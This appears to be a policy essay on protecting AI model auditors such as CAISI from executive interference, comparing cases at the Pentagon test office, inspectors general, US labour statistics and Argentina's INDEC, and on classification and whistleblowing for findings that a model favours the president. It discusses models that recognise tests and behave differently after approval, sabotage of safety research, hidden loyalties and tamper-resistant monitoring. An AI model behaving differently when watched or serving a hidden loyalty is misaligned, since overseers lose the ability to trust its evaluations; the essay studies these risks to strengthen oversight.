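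A model may also behave differently after approval, even if nobody has altered it, because it may recognise when it is being tested. UK AISI already looks for this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and whether they could tell tests from real use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of one of its own models and thought that such awareness might have weakened the results. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour.

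An auditor could reduce the problem by sending routine-looking requests to the live system through ordinary staff accounts, at times the agency does not know. On a classified system, the executive would have to give her those accounts. She could also keep a sealed copy of every approved version and its instructions, so that a later auditor with better tools, or under another president, could test it again.

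## What control of appointments and budgets has done to testing bodies

A sealed copy of a model is useful only if the auditor still has people able to test it. Finding a hidden loyalty can take weeks of skilled work, and whoever appoints the auditor's head and controls its staffing can stop that work without altering any result. Governments have used these powers on CAISI, which had no legal protection against them, and on the Pentagon's weapons test office, the federal inspectors general, the US labour statistics bureau and Argentina's statistics institute, which each had some. None of these cases involved an AI model loyal to anyone, and several have innocent explanations.

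### CAISI's directors

The Commerce Department created CAISI in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, without a statute, so the Trump administration could change its name and emphasis in June 2025 without asking Congress. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint at the time that officials had pursued censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a move from safety towards standards and innovation. Elected governments are entitled to make such changes, and CAISI continued testing models.

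The choice of a director in April 2026 was harder to explain as policy. The department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still being hired. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post story that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in its dispute with the Pentagon.

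Burns would have tested the models of a company he had only recently left, which was a respectable reason to hesitate over him. But CAISI kept Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety, so a past job at an AI company was probably not the whole objection. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. On that account the White House was acting against a company, and nobody has suggested that it feared what Burns might find in a model. CAISI's staff could still conclude that the White House can remove a director within days for something unrelated to his work there, and that no rule obliges anyone to explain why.

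His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July, and Collins (2026) noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. He left about three weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models ended, a decision in which CAISI had little say. He may have left in frustration or for private reasons.

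In November CAISI still had no permanent director. Its acting head, Arvind Raman, also has to run all of NIST, and he is poorly placed to challenge the executive because it can replace him at any time.

### CAISI's reporting line

The White House's role in running CAISI seems to have begun the same spring. According to the report that Reuters relayed, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage CAISI jointly with him about six months before the October plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

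That explanation is plausible, because CAISI's exclusion from decisions was a problem and this is one way to fix it. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Rivalry is another possible motive. In June, Axios described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and an official in such a contest would benefit from having the government's best model testers on his side.

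Before Fall left, two sources familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was continuing its testing and research as usual. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's statement, made during the export-control dispute, that CAISI's researchers had tested the company's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement helped a company the administration had just punished. The visible change was that CAISI stopped publishing its reports, on orders from above.

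### CAISI's money

Published comparisons of CAISI's budget with UK AISI's differ because they include different parts of CAISI's funding. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million a year from Congress and puts it at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies that UK AISI gets about $80 million a year. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI, but it puts CAISI's budget at $15 million by including half of the technology loan as one year's share. That implies a British budget a little under $90 million. The two British figures roughly agree, and exchange rates or the choice of year could explain the remaining gap.

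The lower figure better reflects what CAISI can plan on, since the loan covers only two years. Neither figure looks like a punishment. Congress first set the $10 million while Biden was president and then kept it unchanged, so CAISI's budget was small before anyone in the Trump administration had a reason to quarrel with it. The small budget still makes CAISI easier to damage. CAISI also has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, so the departures that the Associated Press mentions took a larger share of its expertise than they would have taken from the British institute.

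### The Pentagon's weapons test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E, checks whether American weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did badly in tests. The armed services run most of the tests, and the director's office approves and judges them. Like CAISI, the office belongs to the executive branch, whose purchases it examines, but unlike CAISI, it is established by statute.

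The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the president to choose the director without regard to party and with the Senate's consent. The president may remove the director but must tell both Houses of Congress why. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, the director must also send the defence secretary and Congress an annual report, with an unclassified version, by 31 January.

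Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened the Pentagon's operational testing office without removing a director. His memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, put its senior civilian leaders on leave immediately, and ended its contractors' support within a week. The office had no Senate-confirmed director at the time, so he did not have to give Congress reasons for a removal. He gave the director's duties to Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, who knew the work but came from a service whose ships and aircraft the office evaluates.

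The first cut removed between 63 and 76 per cent of the office's civilians, depending on which starting count is used. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) that cites GAO, and 106 of them were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians at work. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 civilian posts just before the memo, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026.

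GAO credited the changes with streamlining some processes. Otherwise its findings were bad:

- The office oversaw 173 weapons programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 a year earlier and fewer than in any of the four previous years.
- Remaining staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some of them in kinds of warfare they did not know.
- For about two months they had trouble reaching test data, which a contractor kept.
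- They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified programmes.

Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) gives different totals for the list, a fall from 251 to 152, probably because its counts are from different dates. It also names the Army's new rifle as one of the programmes that lost independent oversight of operational testing. GAO found that several factors shortened the list, so staff shortages do not account for every deletion.

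Hegseth said he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year and wanted it to get new weapons to troops faster. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cut might speed things up, but with the loss of an independent check (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). Gabe Murphy, a policy analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Military Times that he found it "suspicious" that officials gutted the office before proposing a very large rise in military spending, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). He expects the space-based part of the Golden Dome missile defence system to do badly in real tests.

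Economy and speed are real concerns at the Pentagon, and Hegseth later overhauled its whole purchasing system that November. The explanation would be more convincing if the department had supported it with evidence. He cited a "comprehensive internal review", but according to the letter from Warren's office, by May 2026 the department had neither justified the cut nor provided the analysis of its effects that Congress had required.

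The office's formal link to Congress brought publicity and some new law but did not delay the cut. Warren sent a letter of protest within three weeks (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job, and a Senate committee asked GAO for its review. Hegseth's memo gave the office seven days to issue the first layoff notices. Six rounds of notices went out before a spending law paused layoffs across the government in November 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

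The office also kept reporting. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which Quade signed, came out in March, some weeks after the legal deadline. Nobody has shown that he changed a judgement in it. But his staff assessed fewer weapons and had less time for each, and readers could not tell what more testing would have found. An AI auditor that lost two thirds of its testers could likewise report honestly on every model it examined, but it would probably drop the slowest work first, such as searching a model for aims that nobody yet suspects.

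### The inspectors general

The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general. Congress tightened this rule after Trump removed several inspectors general in 2020, and since 2022 the notice has had to include detailed reasons specific to the case.

On the night of 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The emails cited "changing priorities", and the White House had not notified Congress. Eight of the inspectors general sued. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, wrote that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again a month later, so losing their posts in the meantime did not do them irreparable harm.

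The 30-day notice rule could only delay a dismissal, and it failed to do even that because nobody enforced it in time and the court saw little left to restore. Congress could add a consequence that takes effect without a judge. For an AI auditor, it could require the staff to send all unfinished test results to the oversight committees on the day their director is dismissed without notice, so that a president who skipped the 30 days would lose the advantage of surprise.

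Most of the January dismissals can be explained as a new president replacing officials he distrusted, since he removed too many at once for a single investigation to have prompted them all. That explanation fits less well for Paul Martin, inspector general at the foreign aid agency USAID, who was dismissed the next month. His office reported on 10 February that the administration's aid freeze and staff cuts had left the agency struggling to monitor $8.2 billion in unspent aid. The White House dismissed him the following day without giving a reason.

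The offices went on working under acting heads, many of them career officials. In December 2025 the Pentagon's acting inspector general published a report finding that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of a planned strike in Yemen from his personal phone. The two senior members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, one from each party, had asked for the investigation, which made it hard to drop. The report is the best evidence in these cases that a testing body can keep working without its permanent head, at least for a while. Permanent appointments may matter more in the long run. Trump nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as the Labor Department's inspector general.

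In October 2025 the White House budget office also withheld funds from the council that trains inspectors general and runs their shared website, and several of their sites went offline. The office released part of the money the next month, after two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, objected.

### The labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours Trump ordered the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, fired and claimed without evidence that she had rigged the figures to hurt him.

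The law gives the commissioner of labor statistics a four-year term "unless sooner removed", so it did not protect her from dismissal. Trump gave the jobs figures as his reason for dismissing her. Revisions to these figures happen every month as late survey answers arrive, though these were unusually large. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

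Five weeks later, the bureau, now led by McEntarfer's deputy, was still publishing unfavorable figures. It reported that employers had cut 13,000 jobs in June, the first monthly loss since 2020. A few days later, it estimated that employers had added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than it had first reported.

The bureau's routine helps explain why nothing visible changed after McEntarfer's removal. Career staff collect the data and calculate the results by published methods, release dates are fixed long in advance, and the commissioner sees the numbers only when they are nearly final. The head of an AI auditor usually has far more influence, because she decides which models to test, what to look for and when a result is ready. Removing her would therefore affect the work more than removing McEntarfer did. Testing models for loyalty on a fixed schedule would give an AI auditor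 some of the bureau's resilience.

The Senate also limited what Trump could do with the vacancy. His first nominee, E.J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. Trump withdrew the nomination at the end of September, when Antoni lacked enough support among Republican senators, and later chose an economist from the bureau's staff. The Senate does not confirm CAISI's director, so nobody outside the executive had a comparable chance to question Burns's replacement.

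A shortage of money may have affected the statistics more than the dismissal did, though far fewer people noticed it. Months before the dismissal, the bureau had stopped collecting prices in Buffalo, Lincoln and Provo because it lacked the resources.

### Argentina's inflation figures

A government can interfere with a statistics institute by replacing the staff below its head who make the calculations, as Argentina's did in 2007. Early that year Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of domestic commerce, wanted confidential details of the shops where the statistics institute, INDEC, collected prices. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, refused to provide them because they were secret by law. The government replaced her with somebody close to Moreno.

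Official inflation then settled at a rate that few economists believed. Apart from its reputation, the government had a strong motive to keep the figure low, because it owed large sums on bonds whose payments rose with the official index. The confidentiality law had given Bevacqua a reason to refuse but did not protect her job.

Outsiders could check official inflation figures because anyone can look at prices. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices daily from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. His index came close to official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina it rose nearly three times as fast as the government's. The close match in the other four countries made the Argentine finding hard to dismiss, because it showed that the method did not exaggerate inflation.

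In 2011 the government tried to suppress such estimates by fining private consultancies that published them, so opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, began announcing the average of the private figures. In February 2013 Argentina became the first country the International Monetary Fund had censured over its data. INDEC introduced a new index in 2014, but after a new president took office in December 2015, it stopped publishing inflation figures for several months while it rebuilt its methods. Bevacqua returned to help but lost the job again within weeks, in a dispute with the new head over how long the rebuilding should take.

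Outside measurement exposed the false figures within a few years, but it helped replace them only after about nine years and an election. Outsiders can check commercial AI models as Cavallo checked prices, but they can't check a version that only the government has.

### What the protections achieved

| Body | What the executive did | Legal protection | What the protection achieved | Known effect on the work |
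|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Dropped a director, relied on an acting one, added a reporting line | None | Nothing | Testing continued, public reports stopped |
| Pentagon test office | Cut the staff and suspended its leaders | Direct reports to Congress, reasons for removing the director | Publicity and a new duty to fund the office | Fewer programmes under oversight |
| Inspectors general | Dismissed about 17 at once | 30 days' notice with reasons | A ruling that the dismissals were illegal, with no reinstatement | Critical reports continued under acting heads |
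| Labour statistics bureau | Dismissed the commissioner | A term the president can end, Senate confirmation | An obstacle to the first replacement | None visible |
| Argentina's INDEC | Replaced the price index's head | Secrecy of survey answers | A legal ground for refusing | False inflation figures for years |

No protection in the table prevented a dismissal or a cut, but the table makes legal protection look weaker than it is because it includes only cases in which an executive acted. Nobody can list the times a president considered acting and decided it would be too much trouble. No president has ever dismissed a comptroller general, and the law protecting that post may be part of the reason.

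The executive repeatedly used whatever powers the law did not restrict. The test office's statute dealt with removing a director, but Hegseth cut the staff instead. The notice rule covered each inspector general, but the budget office withheld money from the council they share. A law that protected only CAISI's director would invite similar cuts to its staff or budget.

Publicity depended on whether outsiders could see that a legal duty had gone unmet. The inspectors general could sue because the law required a notice that never came, and Congress could ask why the test office's budget was too small for the work the law required of it. Burns could not point to any such duty. Journalists learned about his removal from unnamed sources, and the official account still differs from theirs.

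### Refusals and resignations

Staff objected in several of these cases, but no refusal reversed a decision. Phyllis Fong, the inspector general at the Department of Agriculture, told colleagues that she would stay because the White House had not followed the law, and she was out of office within days. Bevacqua's refusal may have protected the shops for a short time, but she lost her post for it. Fall gave no public reason for resigning, so his resignation cannot have warned anyone.

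A threat to resign worked in 2004, when James Comey and the FBI director prepared to leave over Bush's surveillance programme. Bush needed them, and the departure of so many senior officials at once, months before an election, would have exposed a secret. A tester's threat to resign would not deter a leader who wants a weaker auditor, because each tester who leaves CAISI in protest takes scarce skills with her and the executive doesn't have to lay her off. Testers would have more influence if they agreed beforehand to resign together and publicly, but many of them would have to give up their jobs over a colleague's finding.

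Testers seem to have achieved more by talking to other auditors. The test office's remaining staff told GAO that they had lost expertise and could not do the work properly, and GAO published what they said without naming them. The former officials who described CAISI's new reporting line to the Associated Press also stayed anonymous, to avoid repercussions for people still working there. Congress could make this easier by giving testers a legal right to report a stopped or altered test to GAO, including the date and the name of the official responsible.

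## Who may see the findings: classification and publication

A legal right to report a stopped test to GAO would help a tester only if she could lawfully describe what the test had found. That depends mostly on whether anyone has classified the finding, and in the United States the officials who make that decision work for the president.

### Who decides what is secret

Congress has passed no general law on what counts as secret, except for nuclear weapons data. Presidents have set the rules by executive order, and the basic ones come from an order Barack Obama signed in 2009. Agency heads and officials they choose may classify information if its release could damage national security. The level (confidential, secret or top secret) depends on how bad the damage would be. The information must also fit one of eight categories, one of which covers weaknesses in systems that matter to national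 security. That could include flaws in an AI model at the Pentagon.

A person generally needs a clearance and a "need to know" to read classified information. An executive agency grants the clearance after investigating the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and whoever holds the information decides whether the person needs to know it. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their staff do.

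In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court limited outside review of security clearance decisions. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because the job required one. The Court held, 5–3, that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but not whether it was right to refuse the clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the president's authority over national security information comes mainly from the Constitution. But he added that courts hesitate to intrude "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which leaves room for a law about AI findings.

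Under *Egan*, courts would rarely examine an agency's reasons for revoking a tester's clearance after an unwelcome result. A 2014 law forbids agencies to revoke clearances in retaliation for whistleblowing, but the tester would have to appeal within the executive branch, where a panel of inspectors general can recommend a remedy and the agency's head decides.

Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. An official who classified the finding "this model favours the president" to save the president embarrassment would break that rule. The rule is hard to enforce because it depends on motive, and the official could truthfully say that the report describes a weakness in a system the armed forces use. Staff who hold the information may challenge the decision, but their last appeal is to a panel of executive officials. Most outsiders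 would never learn of the decision. Judges in freedom-of-information cases usually accept an agency's sworn account of the harm that release would do.

*United States v. Reynolds* (1953) shows what such deference can hide. The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash sued the government and requested the accident report. The Air Force swore that the report contained secrets about equipment on board, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading it. The report, which became available decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment.

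### What CAISI published, and what it stopped publishing

Before June 2026 CAISI regularly published its findings, some of them about political bias. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek covered censorship in their answers, according to NIST. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers another Chinese model, released that November. A NIST presentation (2026) lists "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP [Chinese Communist Party] Narratives" among CAISI's results. So CAISI already knows how to test whether a model favours a ruling party. Its official page assigns it to look for backdoors and covert behaviour in adversaries' systems, but does not mention looking for them in American ones.

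Trump's order of 2 June sets up classified tests of hacking ability. Agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate", but the order does not require anyone to publish them or send them to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the "covered frontier models" it applies to. The order deals only with cyber capabilities, so it does not tell agencies to classify findings about loyalty.

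On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on CAISI's public reports. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, officials ordered the halt amid worries that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and CAISI would probably keep testing models internally.

In his letter of 26 June questioning the halt, Senator Budd (2026) praised the National Security Agency's expertise but argued that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek's security flaws helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Neither seems to have replied publicly.

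The halt was less complete than reports suggested. On 17 July NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares another Chinese model with American ones. The same month CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, also a Chinese model. In a letter, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites that assessment but complains, based on press reports, that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

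If those reports are right, CAISI kept publishing what models could do but stopped publishing results on their political bias. It may have had an innocent reason, such as too few staff to run the political tests. By November ABC News was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Yet on 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The public can still read about CAISI's methods but has seen few results since the summer.

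### The testing framework

The June order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their models. Officials finished it around 1 August. Three days later, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it, although several technology companies had reviewed a draft in Washington that day. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework's release.

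Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that nobody outside the executive can see which companies take part or what legal authority officials claim. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the government's first release as 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out.

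On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of 30 further records, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the office's refusal letter. One record is the framework, a seven-page document that the government says is exempt on several grounds, including national security. Another is a draft order that the government cites as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" that may use a model early. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

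Protect Democracy at least got a definite answer within twelve weeks. Other requesters often wait longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, and that the Education Department takes an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep much of this work secret. A useful test of hacking ability has to resemble a real attack, so the best tasks draw on unpatched software flaws and on techniques that intelligence agencies have seen foreign hackers use. Publishing the tasks would help attackers, who could also use detailed scores to choose which model to steal. Developers could train their models on published tasks until the scores meant little, or keep scores just below a published threshold. The case for secrecy is even stronger for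 biological weapons, since a report on exactly which steps a model made easier could serve as a guide.

The list of trusted partners is sensitive too, because hackers could use it to find out which companies have early access to powerful models. Developers submit their models voluntarily, and some would stop if any test could lead to damaging headlines. Even Hickok (2026) grants in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that few people would object to the order's security measures individually.

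Some of these reasons also apply to findings about loyalty. Suppose a tester finds that a model in government use slants its advice whenever a user types a certain phrase. Until the agencies replace the model, a foreign intelligence service that read her report could use the phrase to mislead officials. Publishing all her test questions would also help a plotter train the next model to pass the test.

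These are reasons to delay a report and withhold parts of it. Security researchers routinely delay their announcements, giving a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they make it public. But these are poor reasons for never telling anyone, because knowing that a model favours the president doesn't help anyone build a weapon. An official might still sincerely believe that the news would harm national security by destroying trust in the government's AI. Officials who work for a president can easily confuse harm to him with harm to the country, so they should not make the decision alone.

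### One finding, from the tester's desk outward

Suppose a CAISI tester gives 800 policy questions to a commercial model that most departments use. The model lists the president's preferred option first 55 per cent of the time, and she concludes that it favours him. Her finding starts out unclassified, because CAISI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations.

An auditor's supervisor can hold back a finding without classifying it. He can call the result inconclusive, ask for more trials or give her other work, and he might be right to want more trials. NIST has already left one unclassified report unpublished. In October 2024 it helped run a red-teaming exercise in which participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had never published the results, although the report was ready before President Biden left office. People familiar with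 the matter told the magazine that the report was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming administration.

The tester may have legal protection if she objects to her supervisor's decision, because the law covers federal employees who report what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority. Since 2012 it has also covered reports that someone is suppressing research, if the suppression would lead to one of those wrongs. She would do best to report the suppression, since a slight bias in a model may not break any law. The office that investigates reprisals against whistleblowers is part of the executive, and Trump dismissed its head in February 2025.

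The commerce secretary can keep the report inside the department, or classify it if he can fit it into one of the eight categories. He could classify it even after a journalist had requested it, provided that nobody had officially released it and a senior official reviewed it. A finding about a chatbot that clerks use fits the categories badly, but it would fit much better if intelligence officers used the same model.

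Nobody may forbid the tester from taking her finding to the department's inspector general, even if it is classified. The commerce secretary has no power to halt the investigation that follows. The defence secretary can halt investigations into sensitive matters in his own department, but Congress must be told when he does. The president could dismiss either department's inspector general, as he did many others in January 2025.

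If she discloses the finding to anyone other than the inspector general, her protection depends on who classified it. The table applies only to findings that reveal wrongdoing the whistleblower law covers.

| Where she takes it | Not classified | Classified by the commerce secretary | Classified by an intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Protected | Protected | Protected |
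| Congress, including the intelligence committees | Protected | Protected if it reveals no intelligence sources or methods | Not protected if she goes directly |
| An allied government | Unclear | Not protected | Not protected |
| A reporter | Protected, unless it contains a developer's trade secrets | Not protected | Not protected |

The June order gives the main decision in the classified testing process to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency. If the tester made her discovery while working on that process, she could lose the direct route to Congress that she would have had if the commerce secretary alone had classified the discovery.

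The intelligence committees might not be told of the finding. The president must keep them informed about intelligence activities, but testing an office assistant is not an intelligence activity. If the finding did reach them, a chair could decline to pursue it, and the rules of both chambers forbid members to reveal classified information on their own.

The Senate committee can vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the committee can ask the full Senate to decide. The House has a similar procedure, which its committee used in 2018 to release a memo criticising the surveillance of Carter Page, but Trump approved of that release. Neither chamber seems to have ever published classified information over a president's objection.

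A single member could also read the finding aloud in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel did this in 1971 with parts of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for it, though his colleagues could still have punished him.

The tester would need the classifying agency's approval to share a classified finding with Britain. But UK AISI could run the same 800 questions on the same commercial model, and American classification would not cover its results. British ministers might still prefer not to publish them.

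A tester who gave a classified finding to a reporter could go to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917, which makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years for sending a news site a report on Russian hacking before the 2016 election. A news site that published the finding would face much less legal risk. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers.

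### What Congress could change

Congress could make the rule against hiding wrongdoing easier to enforce by basing it on the finding's subject instead of the official's motive. A law could forbid officials to classify any finding about how a model treats American officeholders, candidates or parties, with exceptions for intelligence sources and for weaknesses that agencies have not yet fixed. A tester could then show from a finding's subject that classifying it was unlawful. A 1992 law set a precedent by creating an independent board to order the release of records on President Kennedy's assassination and letting only the president overrule it. A president could argue that a similar law for AI findings invades his constitutional authority, and *Egan* does not settle whether he would win.

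The simplest duty would require CAISI to send every loyalty result to the chair and the senior minority member of the relevant committees within 30 days, along with a list of any tests that were stopped. Members could read a classified report without its being published, which answers most of the security argument. But they might be unable to do much about it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, briefed on President Bush's secret surveillance programme, could not consult his staff, so he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand and kept a sealed copy. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not explain further. The public found out two years later from Edward Snowden's leak. A duty to report therefore needs to let members discuss the result with cleared staff and reveal the conclusion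 after a fixed date.

In August several senators asked the administration to explain its limits on access to AI models in an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary (U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). CAISI could report in the same way, publishing which model it tested and what it concluded while keeping the questions secret. This would suit a finding that a model favours the president, but it would work badly for a clean result, because readers could not tell whether the auditor had looked properly. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, an auditor who did not know whom the model served found nothing. A public summary should therefore at least state whether the tests named the president, how many trials the auditor ran, and what access the auditor had. A trusted outsider with a clearance, such as GAO, could check the rest.

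**Safer routes for whistleblowers.** Forethought recommends letting national security whistleblowers speak to Congress. The most useful change would protect a tester who takes a finding to an intelligence committee, whichever agency classified it. The committees already have secure rooms and cleared staff, so little secret information would leak. Congress could also let judges restore a security clearance that an agency revoked as a reprisal, which Blackmun's opinion in *Egan* left room for. The tester would also need a lawyer, and lawyers can lose their clearances too. In March 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, who had represented the whistleblower in the Ukraine case. A federal judge provisionally blocked the revocation that December.

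**Automatic logs.** Forethought proposes logging government AI use and having software flag suspicious behaviour to a body such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. Individual testers would not have to risk their careers, and an official could not quietly stop an alert that went straight to a judge. But if federal staff held a million conversations with AI a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the court would receive a thousand false alarms daily. The software should therefore look for patterns across many conversations, which would also help it detect a slight bias. Like the model it monitors, it would need protection from tampering. The law on presidential records leaves a president in control of logs from his own advisers while he is in office, so Congress would have to provide specifically for those conversations, where a slanted answer could matter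 most.

Before they have any results on a commercial model, CAISI and UK AISI could agree to exchange all of them on a fixed date. An American official who wanted to suppress a result would then have to break the agreement or explain to the British why the result was missing. The two institutes still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, a month after the order to stop, but Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so neither government had much reason to protect it. Exchanging results on American models would require the developers' consent and would not cover the versions that only the US government uses.
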